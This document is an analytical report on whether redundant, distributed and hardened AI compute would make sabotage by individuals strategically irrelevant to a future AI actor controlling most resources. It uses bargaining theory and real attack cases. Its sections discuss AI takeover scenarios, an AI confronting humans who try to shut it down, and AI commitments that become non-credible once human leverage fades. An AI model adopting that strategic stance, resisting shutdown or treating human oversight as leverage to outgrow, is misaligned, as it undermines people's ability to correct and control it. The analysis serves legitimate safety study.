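# Redundancy, distribution and hardening of AI compute as protection against sabotage by individuals

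## What is being protected, and why its vulnerability matters

Modern AI systems run in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips that need constant electricity and cooling. One determined person can damage such a building. For the company that owns it, this is a matter of guards, insurance and lost business. It would become a political question if AI systems controlled most of the world's machines and money and had reached an arrangement with humanity that most people accepted. The question would then be whether the AI systems had to care about the few people who objected, each of whom could disable a data center for a while.

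Objectors have leverage if the AI systems would concede something to avoid damage to a data center. The systems might offer better terms, or drop a plan that would make more enemies. But perhaps losing a data center would matter as little to them as a broken window does to a supermarket chain, which pays for the glass without changing its plans.

The blog Cold Takes argued that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against us. Whether this will happen is disputed, but the question here is how much a few people could still do about it if it did.

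### The parts of compute

"Compute" means the chips that run AI together with the power, cooling, buildings and networks they need. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, divides a data center's electricity use into nested layers, which also serve as a list of its parts. The innermost layer is the GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. The next layer is the servers, which add ordinary processors, storage and internal connections. The third layer adds the switches that link the servers to one another, and the outermost adds the facility's lighting, cooling and electrical losses.

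These sites employ few people for their size. Fortune's *Inside today’s AI data centers* (2026) says that data centers exist to maximize computing power rather than jobs. An older data center might fill 100,000 to 300,000 square feet in a single city building. According to Fortune, the new AI sites can cover millions of square feet and need hundreds of megawatts, or even a gigawatt, and a single GPU costs $25,000 or more.

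The chips are used for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that inference works better close to its users, because distance adds delay, while training can go almost anywhere. Operators therefore tend to put training in cheap rural regions and keep the time-sensitive equipment nearer to cities, according to SpaceDaily. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, but running the model requires compute.

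### What stops, and in what order

When mains power fails, batteries run the computers until generators take over, which can take up to ten seconds according to the trade magazine Mission Critical. The generators can then run the site for as long as their fuel lasts. Often nobody outside notices. ITLDC's *Utility Power Disturbance* (2025), a hosting company's notice about a site in Barcelona, describes an automatic switch to generators with over 30 hours of fuel and no effect on customers' equipment. Google Cloud (2026) reported that at a building in London in October 2026, the generators did not take over and the batteries ran flat. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) put the disruption at about six hours. It affected one of the three "availability zones" in Google's London region. A zone is a data center, or a group of them, that the operator keeps separate from its neighbors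 so that they do not all fail together.

Cooling leaves less time, because it stops when its own power stops, while the computers keep running on battery and giving off heat. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes the engineering firm Cundall's simulations of a total loss of mains power. Simulated temperatures passed the industry's limits within seconds when there was neither backup power for the cooling equipment nor a reserve of cold water. A tank of chilled water made the largest difference, and it kept temperatures acceptable throughout in the liquid-cooled design the firm studied.

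Overheating doesn't have to ruin servers, because they can be shut down first. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage dip at a Dutch site led to a cooling failure and interruptions of nearly 15 hours, according to Google Cloud. w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud's Netherlands zone* (2026) reports that Google shut the equipment down to prevent damage. Two months earlier, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in Virginia overheated, and its servers turned themselves off above a set temperature to protect the hardware, according to status messages preserved by IsDown (2026). The trading platform Coinbase lost core functions for more than five hours, but AWS had five other zones in the region and moved traffic away from the overheated one, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*.

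Losing the network is different because the chips keep running without a connection to the outside. IncidentHub's *The July 24, 2026 AWS us-west-2 Outage* (2026) describes about 20 minutes in which connections from outside the region failed while traffic inside it continued. A model serving the public from that region would have been unreachable, but a training run contained within it could have continued.

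A data center without staff can keep running on the first day, but nobody is there to make repairs. In an earlier cooling failure at an AWS site in Tokyo, the automatic controls failed and engineers had to check equipment by hand, according to The Stack. However, people also contribute to outages. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), from the data center body Uptime Institute, found that 92% of the operators who answered the question considered human error at least a minor contributor to their significant outages.

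In the same report's 2025 survey, half of the operators had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years, and operators rated about one in ten of these outages serious or severe. Power was the main cause in 45% of the most recent cases, and it is again the leading cause in Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026). Damage from an attacker would therefore add to the accidental failures that owners of compute already face frequently. These figures describe data centers in general, however, and Donnellan and colleagues consider the large AI sites too new to judge. They note that operators built some of these sites quickly and with relatively little backup, but that newer ones seem to have more.

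### Weights, capacity and the ability to rebuild

"Destroying a data center" can mean three quite different losses, and arguments about sabotage go wrong when they slide from one to another.

A model survives as long as one good copy of its weights exists somewhere. Theft does not count as loss here, because the owner still has the weights. Owners of ordinary data sometimes fail to keep a good copy. A battery fire at a South Korean government site in 2025 permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes, according to Donnellan and colleagues.

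Compute capacity is lost when working chips fail or lose power or cooling. The model is intact, but there is less hardware to run it on. The loss can be measured by the share of compute out of action and by the recovery time, from the damage until capacity is restored. A server that shuts itself down because of heat may be running again the same day, but a burned server is out of action until it is replaced.

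Iran's drone strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf in March 2026 show that data and computing capacity can be lost separately. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later, AWS announced it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates. Most customers had long since resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Restoring capacity took longer, and AWS was still replacing equipment. A similar attack on an AI company with copies of its models elsewhere would have destroyed machines and caused months of delay, but the company would not have lost any models.

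AWS could at least order replacements. It would lose the ability to rebuild if the chip plants, the makers of electrical equipment or the skilled workers were no longer available. With all of them in place, rebuilding can be quick. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But Donnellan and colleagues describe an existing global shortage of generators, transformers and other critical equipment, with some owners turning to second-hand units.

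Rebuilding is also where AI most clearly depends on people. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI: a population of AI systems, with its own chips, power plants and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She points out that such systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the physical equipment they run on just to avoid powering down. To grow, they would also have to mine raw materials, make chips and construct buildings. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk about when this might happen, she restates the condition as needing no cognitive or physical input from human labor.

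Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to arrive within ten years, a personal forecast that she expects many people to find absurd. Until such AI arrives, people can hurt an AI system without damaging anything, by declining to work for it. This also gives them bargaining power, which fences and backup copies do not reduce.

### Who controls the compute, and who attacks it

The "AI actor" is whoever controls the compute and decides how to use it. Today these are companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in some countries the state is also involved. The scenarios concern possible successors, either a single AI system or a coalition of AI systems, that would make these decisions themselves.

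Evidence about companies therefore has to stand in for evidence about AI systems, and it does so better on some points than on others. Delivery times for electrical transformers depend mostly on the factories that make them, so companies' experience should apply to AI buyers too. It is a weaker guide to how much an AI system would give up to avoid an outage, because that depends on the owner's situation and goals. A cloud company has customers who may leave, shareholders who may complain and a police force to call. An AI coalition might have none of these, and might care about things that no company cares about.

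An "individual attacker" is one person or a handful of people, acting without state backing, who try to damage compute or what it depends on. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services, nonstate actors and insiders as possible threats to advanced AI sites. An insider counts as an individual attacker if they act alone, such as an employee with a grudge, but not if they work for a foreign service.

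States are far more capable attackers than individuals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made state sabotage the basis of a theory of deterrence, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals answer any one state's bid for AI dominance by disabling its AI projects. A state can hit several sites in one campaign and then attack again, as happened in the Gulf, where Haranas notes that drone activity disrupted AWS again weeks after the first strikes. Protection that fails against an air force may be enough against an individual. We can therefore learn from the Gulf strikes how damage and recovery work, but little about what an individual could achieve.

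### Five protective measures and the way they fail together

The owner of compute has five main ways to reduce the effect of an attack. Storing copies of the weights in several places preserves a model if one site is destroyed. Distribution, or placing compute at many separate locations, limits the share that any one event can disable. On-site power keeps the chips running during problems on the public grid. Hardening makes a single site more difficult to enter, damage or disable. Automated repair uses machines to find faults and replace broken parts, which shortens recovery time and could eventually eliminate the need for human technicians.

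Owners sometimes adopt these measures for reasons other than fear of attack. American developers are building power plants beside their data centers largely because a grid connection can take years, according to Brookings, so any protection this gives is a by-product. Hardening is less likely to be a by-product. Reinforced or underground buildings are available but expensive, and Brookings doubts that they would reliably withstand sustained drone swarms, although that is a threat from armies rather than individuals.

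Several of these measures rely on redundancy, which means having more capacity or more copies than are needed when nothing fails. Redundancy is easily confused with distribution, which doesn't by itself provide spare capacity. If work is distributed across ten equal sites that all run at full capacity, losing one site stops a tenth of the work. If an eleventh equal site is added and the same work is spread across all eleven, losing any one reduces the amount of work done only until the others take over its share. This leaves one site's worth of capacity unused on a normal day.

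That arithmetic assumes that sites fail independently. Someone who must not oversleep might set two electric alarm clocks. If each fails independently on one night in a hundred, both fail on one night in ten thousand. But if both plug into the same socket, one power cut stops both, so the second clock adds much less safety than it seemed to. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables many sites or copies at once, including the spares meant to replace them.

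Redundant data center systems have failed together in several incidents. On a July day when London stayed above 35 degrees well into the evening, Google lost a site to what its incident report called a "simultaneous failure of multiple, redundant cooling systems", according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*. In Bahrain, damage spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Distance between sites does not protect them from a fault in software they share. In November 2026, a hidden bug and a network upgrade together brought down Microsoft services around the world for more than 24 hours, affecting OpenAI and Anthropic among others, Haranas reports. These incidents were caused by weather, a state at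 war and a programming error rather than an individual attacker, but that alone does not prove that an individual could never set off something similar.

The five measures together might make individual attacks strategically irrelevant, meaning that the possibility of such attacks would change none of the AI actor's major choices, even if some attacks still caused loss. This might be true for the weights long before it is true for capacity or the ability to rebuild. Even then, people would not necessarily lose bargaining power, because sabotage is only one of the things they could threaten or withhold. An AI actor that no longer feared for its data centers might still need the workers who keep them running.

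## When an attack would be strategically irrelevant

One way to test whether attacks are strategically irrelevant is to compare how an AI actor would behave if individuals could attack its data centers with how it would behave if they couldn't. The attacks are irrelevant to the actor if it would make the same major choices either way, offering people the same terms, keeping the same agreements and following the same plans.

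Whether sabotage changes an AI actor's choice depends on both the damage and how close the choice was. Suppose an AI actor prefers its favorite plan to the runner-up by an amount worth 5% of its yearly output. The runner-up would anger fewer people and so avoid sabotage worth 2%. The AI actor keeps its favorite plan, but it would have switched if the favorite had led by only 1%. An attack is therefore irrelevant only to particular choices. Attacks that could never make an AI actor abandon its agreement with humanity might still affect where it puts its next data center, but that choice is too small to count as major here.

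Leverage is the most that the AI actor would concede to people to avoid the damage they could do. An attack can be relevant without giving anyone leverage, because an AI actor that concedes nothing may still make a major choice in response to the threat, such as watching everyone more closely.

Irrelevance is also different from being harmless, unlikely or survivable. The supermarket chain's broken windows do some harm but are irrelevant to its plans. Serious accidents at nuclear reactors are very unlikely, but they influence whether and where countries build reactors. The 1983 bombing of the U.S. Marine barracks in Beirut killed 241 people and put the United States in no danger of collapse, but the country withdrew its soldiers from Lebanon. Kydd and Walter (2006), in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, argue that it did so because its interest in Lebanon was only marginal, so the losses outweighed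 the value of staying.

### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

Political scientists have studied threats and concessions mostly between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight when both sides could avoid the costs of war by agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

His example has two players dividing $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player ($50 minus $20), so both do better under any split that gives each more than $30.

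In the general version, sides A and B dispute something of size 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, relative to the value of what is at stake. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer any agreement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This "bargaining range" exists whenever fighting is costly, provided that there is one true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide what is at stake. The range is wider if they dislike risk.

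Let A be the AI actor and B be humanity. The damage that people can do to data centers is part of *c*<sub>A</sub>. The AI actor refuses any share below *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, so people can get at most 1 − *p* + *c*<sub>A</sub>. Suppose the AI actor would win with probability *p* = 0.9 and *c*<sub>A</sub> is 0.05. People could then get up to 15% of what is in dispute. If better protection cut *c*<sub>A</sub> to 0.01, they could get up to 11%. Spare sites could therefore worsen the best deal available to people without changing who would win.

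Mohseni (2026) models bargaining between humans and AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, people have leverage because the AI depends on what they supply, such as labor and infrastructure, and because they can do damage if bargaining fails. The damage is measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources at full productivity. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before AI only if its dependence on them and the damage they can do, added together, exceed the share of resources people need to be better off. If the AI's output grows much faster than the damage people can do, the damage fraction shrinks toward zero, even if people become no less able to cause damage. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that growing capability will erode both kinds of leverage.

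If a bargaining range always exists, something else must explain why wars happen. Fearon's two main explanations are private information and commitment problems. Each side has private information about its own strength and reason to exaggerate it. In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a certain deal to war, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it. Fearon finds a third explanation, that some things can't be divided, less convincing, and Powell (2006) argues that these cases are also commitment problems. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so that chance still decides whether a particular dispute ends in fighting.

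Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger killed after trusting the other can't retaliate later.

A similar problem arises when one side is getting stronger, because the other side may attack early if it expects worse terms later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of Germany's fear of a rising Russia, which some historians regard as a major cause of World War I. Russia might have prevented the war with a credible promise not to expand its influence, but it had no way to make one.

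Protection against sabotage could make an AI actor's promises less credible. Such an actor might lose a lot from attacks today but almost nothing in ten years, once it has built many more sites. It might gladly promise generous terms forever, but in ten years the threat of sabotage would no longer give it a reason to keep the promise. People who foresee this have a reason to use their leverage while it lasts, even though both sides would prefer a binding agreement.

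Mohseni reaches the same conclusion in a two-period model. People halt the transition to more independent AI if the later agreement would give them less than the present one, and a binding promise would prevent any halt that leaves both sides worse off. He recommends creating ways to bind AI while people can still halt it. Binding AI is partly an unsolved technical problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the holder of powerful AI could reassure other countries, notes that current training methods sometimes fail to make AI systems follow their written specifications. Countries also lack good ways to verify one another's claims about their systems.

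Fear of attack can also make the AI side more aggressive. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which human authorities either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Once the AI's incentive to confront people passes a threshold, conflict is the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice). The paper suggests that an AI that expected an imminent human attack would have a stronger incentive to confront people.

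### People who reject the settlement

Fearon treats each side as a single decision maker, but in the scenario here, most people have accepted an arrangement with the AI actor and a few have not. The closest parallel is in research on civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000) uses "spoilers" for leaders and parties who think a peace threatens their interests and use violence to undermine it. By this definition, spoilers exist only once there is a peace process to spoil, so a bombing before then would be an ordinary act of war.

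Stedman sorts spoilers by what they want. Limited spoilers have a specific demand, such as redress for a grievance, and may make great sacrifices for it. Total spoilers want exclusive power and won't change their goals. Greedy spoilers ask for more when the likely losses and risks are small and for less when they are large. A settlement can accommodate a limited spoiler by meeting its demand, and a greedy one if someone also prevents further demands. Stedman thinks the only options for total spoilers are to defeat them or to marginalize them until they can do little damage.

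Dealing with several spoilers at once is hard. In Rwanda, the United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless President Habyarimana carried out an agreement he had signed. The threat put pressure on him, but it also emboldened a second spoiler, a group of extremists who rejected the agreement altogether. An AI actor facing many unconnected objectors would have a worse version of this problem, because a policy that satisfied some might provoke others.

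Stedman's spoilers led parties and armies. After one of them returned to war in Angola in 1992, about 300,000 people died. An individual attacker has far less power but might still be a spoiler, because spoilers don't always need to cause enough damage to outweigh the benefits of peace.

*Sabotaging the Peace* (2003), an earlier article by Kydd and Walter, argues that extremists exploit uncertainty between negotiating moderates. An attack can persuade one side that the other side's moderates can't be trusted to keep a deal. Their later article gives the example of the Iranian radicals who took 52 Americans hostage in Tehran in 1979. Three days earlier, Iran's relatively moderate prime minister had met the U.S. national security adviser, and photographers had caught them shaking hands.

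Suppose an individual destroys one data center after human governments have promised to prevent such attacks. The AI actor could easily replace the building, but it might wonder whether the governments had tried to stop the attacker, especially if they seemed able to. If it concluded that the promise was worthless, it might abandon its own side of the bargain. A spare data center wouldn't prevent this, though good evidence that the attacker acted alone would. So the size of the damage doesn't fully determine whether an attack is strategically relevant. Still, GSDRC's research summary *Peace building and spoilers* reports that spoilers don't doom a settlement, and that imposed or badly designed settlements can encourage spoiling.

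### How much the damage would be worth

A simple model gives a rough idea of the leverage that comes from damage alone. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Let *L* be the share of a year's output that the AI actor expects to lose to attacks:

*L* = attempts per year × success rate × share of capacity hit × outage in years

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year and 5% succeed. The AI actor has 20 equal sites, and each success disables one of them for 30 days. Each of the five successes would remove a twentieth of capacity for 30/365 of a year, and together they would reduce yearly output by about 2.1%. With 100 sites and three-day outages, they would reduce it by about 0.04%.

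| Equal sites | Outage | Yearly loss (*L*) | Value of a deal that stops half the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 days | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 30 days | 0.41% | 0.21% |
| 20 | 3 days | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 3 days | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The last column is one upper limit on what the AI actor would concede. It assumes the actor is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $1 for certain. Such an actor never concedes more than the deal saves it, which is *L* times the share of attacks that the deal would stop.

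The cost of protection sets the other limit. If guards or extra sites could prevent the same losses more cheaply, the AI actor would buy those instead. It would therefore concede at most the smaller of the loss that the deal would avert and the cost of averting that loss through protection. In the first row of the table, a deal that stops half the attacks is worth 1.0% of yearly output. If protection with the same effect costs 0.3%, people can get at most 0.3%. If the AI actor is going to build the extra sites for reasons unrelated to sabotage, that protection adds no cost, and people can get nothing for the losses it prevents.

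The AI actor's output might be so large that even these small percentages of it could matter a great deal to the people receiving them. In an AI economy producing $100 trillion a year, 2.1% would be about $2 trillion. If AI makes the resources in human hands 100 times as productive, the form of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations implies that people need only 1% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that needed nothing from people and didn't care about them would agree to leave them that share if a breakdown in bargaining would deprive it of more than 1% of its potential output. A deal that stopped half the attacks in the first row of the table would just meet this condition, but in the bottom row even a deal that stopped every attack would fall far short.

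The model can greatly overstate or understate losses. It overstates them if there is spare capacity, because it assumes every site is fully busy. It understates them if large attacks also cause long outages. Suppose nine in ten successful attacks disable 1% of capacity for three days, while the tenth disables 20% for 100 days. Multiplying the average share by the average outage gives a yearly loss of 0.5%, but calculating the loss from each kind of attack and adding the two gives 2.8%. Almost all of this comes from the rare large attack, so a common-cause failure could matter far more than the typical case suggests.

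The four numbers also depend on one another. Moving from 20 sites to 100 cuts the damage from each successful attack by a factor of five. But if weaker security at the smaller sites raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the yearly loss would stay the same.

### The assurance problem

A threat to damage a data center is useful for bargaining only if the person making it can make the AI actor safer in return for a concession. An individual attacker can't do this, because they can promise to stop but have no control over anyone else.

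Suppose that 100 different people make the 100 attempts in the first row of the table, and one of them offers to stop in return for a concession. Accepting the offer would prevent a hundredth of the expected loss, or about 0.02% of yearly output. Even if each outage lasted a whole year, and attacks therefore reduced the AI actor's output by a quarter, stopping one person would save only 0.25% of yearly output. The AI actor could lose a large share of its output to sabotage and still have little reason to negotiate with any particular saboteur.

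Giving in to an attacker could also encourage more attacks. Kydd and Walter report that governments which have given in to terrorists before are more likely to face further attacks. They argue that Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000 encouraged Hamas to begin the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that started later that year. If a concession persuades one attacker to stop and two others to start, it causes more attacks than it prevents. Similarly, Fearon describes how states may go to war because a concession would suggest to others that they are reluctant to fight.

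Kydd and Walter, however, cite the political scientist Robert Pape's finding that substantial concessions closely followed half of all suicide terrorist campaigns between 1980 and 2003. The timing doesn't prove that the attacks caused the concessions, but it would be strange if they had played no part. But these were campaigns, usually run by organizations that could end them. Kydd and Walter also note that states rarely give in when important interests are at stake, and that a state can defeat a strategy of inflicting harm by protecting its likely targets well enough.

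An AI actor might instead make a concession to everyone, without negotiating with any attacker. For example, if most attackers were angry about losing their homes to new power plants, the actor could stop building on inhabited land. Many of them would then lose their motive to attack without having promised anything. This seems to be the most plausible way for unorganized individuals to have leverage. It works only if their grievances are similar enough for one policy to satisfy many of them, and if the policy doesn't encourage others to attack for something else.

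The AI actor could also pay someone able to restrain attackers, most obviously a government with a police force, but the government would then have most of the leverage. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. By the same reasoning, a government could charge for keeping order if no one else in its territory could do it, but not if it were one of several interchangeable security providers.

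### Four hard cases

The formula for *L* covers ordinary, repeated damage to machines. For other kinds of attack, the definition of strategic irrelevance can give a different answer from the formula.

Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of permanently destroying everything the AI actor has. The expected loss in the current year is only 0.1% of that year's output, but the AI actor would also lose the output of every later year. If it values its whole future at 50 times one year's output, the expected loss is 5% of a year's output. An actor that dislikes risk would give up still more to avoid it. Such an attack would probably change major choices, so it would be relevant even though it is very unlikely. This wouldn't necessarily give anyone leverage, because the AI actor might remove the risk by storing copies of itself elsewhere.

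A race between AI actors creates the opposite difficulty, because a small, temporary loss of compute could have permanent effects. Suppose that winning is worth 20 years of output, and that an actor's chance of winning falls from 50% to 45% if it loses 1% of its compute at the wrong moment. The expected loss is one year of output, or 100 times what the formula gives. Attacks that slowed every competitor equally would matter much less.

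People might have a lot of leverage during such a race, but they would struggle to win concessions with it. A concession that used up 1% of the AI actor's compute would hurt its chances as much as losing that 1% to an attack. It would therefore prefer to promise a reward to be delivered after it wins, but by then the race would no longer give it a reason to keep the promise. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Redundancy that makes attacks irrelevant in normal times might not do so during the race.

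An individual might also attack the people who work with the AI actor instead of the machines. Kydd and Walter call the general strategy "intimidation". Terrorists attack a government's visible supporters, such as mayors, police officers and prosecutors, to show that cooperating with the government is dangerous and that it can't protect those who do. For an AI actor, the equivalent supporters might be technicians or the officials who carry out its agreement with humanity. If they became too frightened to continue, backup copies would not replace them.

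The strategic relevance of attacks on an AI actor's human partners depends on how much it needs them. Cotra's self-sufficient AI could lose all of them and keep running. But an AI actor that cared about people would have a reason to prevent such attacks even if it no longer needed anyone's help. Attacks on people could therefore still influence what the AI actor did after attacks on compute had become irrelevant.

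The remaining case is an attacker who wants no deal, such as someone who believes that AI systems should not exist. This is Stedman's total spoiler on a very small scale. No concession would stop this person, so the AI actor has no reason to offer one, and the attacker has no leverage however much damage they do. But the attacks could still be relevant, because the AI actor might restrict everybody's freedom to find the few who can't be bargained with. People who had kept to the agreement would then lose freedom because of someone they couldn't control.

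Stedman also describes a "departing-train" strategy, which international organizers used in Cambodia when they went ahead with an election whether or not the Khmer Rouge took part. A peace process run this way may still need active protection from those left behind, but they no longer decide whether it continues. An AI actor that responded this way to total spoilers would repair the damage and keep its agreement with everyone else, so the attacks would be strategically irrelevant even if they never stopped.

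## What one person can destroy

The calculations above assume that a successful attack disables one site for days or weeks. An AI actor with many sites could absorb such losses, so the argument that sabotage won't matter depends heavily on the premise that one person can do only small, local damage. Most known attacks fit this premise. It is open to doubt because a few losses, some of them accidental, were much larger, and because there are kinds of attack that no individual is yet known to have carried out.

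### Attacks on data centers and their power supply

In April 2021, the FBI arrested a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*. He did no damage, and he went to prison after pleading guilty.

Even a successful attack would probably have achieved less than he wanted. A bombed building would have stayed out of service for much longer than the AWS data center in Virginia that overheated in 2026, but the region's other zones would have kept running.

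In June 2026, a 23-year-old man allegedly attacked a substation that supplies data centers in Mesa, Arizona. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* puts the damage at $150,000, about the price of six GPUs. The suspect went to the hospital in critical condition with severe burns, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*. Neither outlet mentions any interruption at the data centers.

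Attackers in Europe have caused larger losses. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) reviews recent attacks by people who see modern technology as a threat to humanity or nature. It describes only one fire at a European data center, which took place in November 2025 at a construction site for AI computing in Meudon, France. A fire in an unfinished building can only delay future capacity, because no chips are running there yet. Most of the other infrastructure attacks it reviews cut off electricity or disrupted railways.

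The table below compares the two American cases with attacks that cut or threatened power supplies. The European figures come from Lubrano. The status of the German investigations comes from dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026) and, for the January blackout in Berlin, from Mandurino's *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (2026).

| Case | Damage | Disruption | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
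| Amazon plot, Virginia, 2021 | None | None | Guilty plea, ten years in prison |
| Substation in Mesa, Arizona, June 2026 (alleged) | About $150,000 | None reported | Trial due in March 2027 |
| Metcalf substation, California, 2013 | About $15 million | No major blackout, but nearly four weeks of repairs | No charges in the following decade |
| Two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, 2022 | No figure here | About 45,000 customers, some for four days | No arrests in the first year |
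| Tesla factory in Grünheide, Germany, 2024 | Several hundred million euros, by Tesla's estimate | Several days without production | Lubrano gives none |
| Power supply in Cannes, France, 2025 | Lubrano gives no figure | About 160,000 homes | Lubrano gives none |
| Adlershof technology park, Berlin, 2025 | Tens of millions of euros | Tens of thousands of households, for days | Four suspects under investigation a year later |
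| Power supply in Berlin, January 2026 | Lubrano gives no figure | About 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, some for days | Suspects reportedly identified in July 2026 |

Lubrano attributes the German and French attacks to anarchists, mostly in small cells, who count as individual attackers in the sense used here. The people behind the Metcalf and Moore County attacks might not count, because the authorities did not publicly establish who they were.

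The Berlin blackout was the city's largest since the Second World War, according to n-tv's *Stromausfall im Januar* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Großer Stromausfall* (2026) reported that 30,500 of the 45,000 affected homes and businesses still had no power two days after it began. Reconnecting everyone took several days. This is a serious emergency for a city in January, but an AI actor with a hundred sites, one of them in the affected district, would lose about 0.02% of a year's output if that site were down for a week.

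Repair time and outage length can differ greatly. The Metcalf substation took far longer to repair than Berlin's power took to return, but hardly anyone noticed because the California grid had other routes for the electricity. The harm from an attack therefore depends less on the equipment it damages than on whether something else can do the same job.

The loss also depends on who needed the equipment. Tesla's loss at Grünheide was more than a thousand times the damage in Mesa, presumably mostly from cars the factory couldn't build. A data center with working generators could have kept running until its fuel ran out. Without them, its expensive machines would have stood idle, like Tesla's, because of damage to something much cheaper.

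The attackers often hurt people other than their intended targets. An attack in Grenoble in 2022 cut power to thousands of people and hundreds of businesses, although Lubrano reports that it was aimed at two makers of electronic components. In Berlin, an anarchist network, the Vulkangruppe, claimed responsibility for the attack and said it had meant to hit the fossil fuel industry rather than cause blackouts, according to hirado.hu's *Továbbra sincs áram több tízezer háztartásban a német fővárosban* (2026). Lubrano reports that the group also presented the attack as a blow against the electricity use of AI data centers, but he doesn't report that any data center stopped working. If this is typical, individuals who try to damage compute through the public grid may harm their neighbors more than the AI actor.

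### What the known cases leave out

Nobody has a complete list of such attacks. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) explains that most are low-profile and that databases often file them under another cause. Even the Unabomber, who waged an 18-year campaign against technology, is often classed as an environmentalist. Companies may also keep quiet about small incidents. The true number of attacks is therefore higher than the known number, though the missing ones are probably small, because an attack that caused a blackout would be hard to hide.

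Policing creates a different gap in the evidence. In another American case, a group with ties to white supremacists trained for an attack on the power grid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants with Ties to White Supremacy Sentenced in Connection with Plot*. One defendant received six and a half years in prison for conspiring to destroy an energy facility, and two others were sentenced for firearms offenses. We can't tell how much damage they would have done, or how many other people considered an attack but gave up because they expected to go to prison.

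The modest losses in the table therefore occurred while police were working to prevent sabotage. An AI actor that relied on human governments for this protection would benefit from it, but its losses could rise if the governments stopped trying. The table is little help in estimating by how much.

Counts of attacks also depend on the definition used. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, McCabe (2026) examines anti-AI violence for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. He identifies two attacks in the United States that meet his definition of terrorism, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). Both took place in April 2026 and neither killed anyone. His definition requires an intention to kill, so it would exclude someone who destroyed an empty data center to stop AI, which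 is the kind of attack that matters here.

McCabe's analysis also covers vandalism of Flock Safety's AI license-plate cameras in the United States. By early September 2026, people had destroyed more than 240 of them. The cameras are cheap, numerous and spread over a large area, so they show how a very distributed system might fare against many unconnected attackers. Each attack removes one camera and leaves the others working.

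There is no sign so far of an organization behind the attacks on AI. McCabe found no links between the people responsible for the two April attacks, and Lubrano describes separate individuals and cells that have chosen similar targets. The attacks might still come in waves, because one can inspire another. In April 2026, police in Rome arrested a man who allegedly used an Instagram account with over 200,000 followers to encourage attacks on major institutions. A model that treats attempts as independent would underestimate how many could happen in the same month.

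The number of attackers could also grow greatly if AI systems came to control most of the economy. McCabe notes that political movements have sometimes turned to sabotage after concluding that peaceful methods were hopeless. South Africa's African National Congress formed an armed wing in 1961, after police fired on protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the party. Cold War protests against nuclear power, however, remained mostly peaceful. Today's opponents of AI can vote, sue and campaign against a new data center. People living under a settlement they reject might have none of these options, and a larger share might turn to violence.

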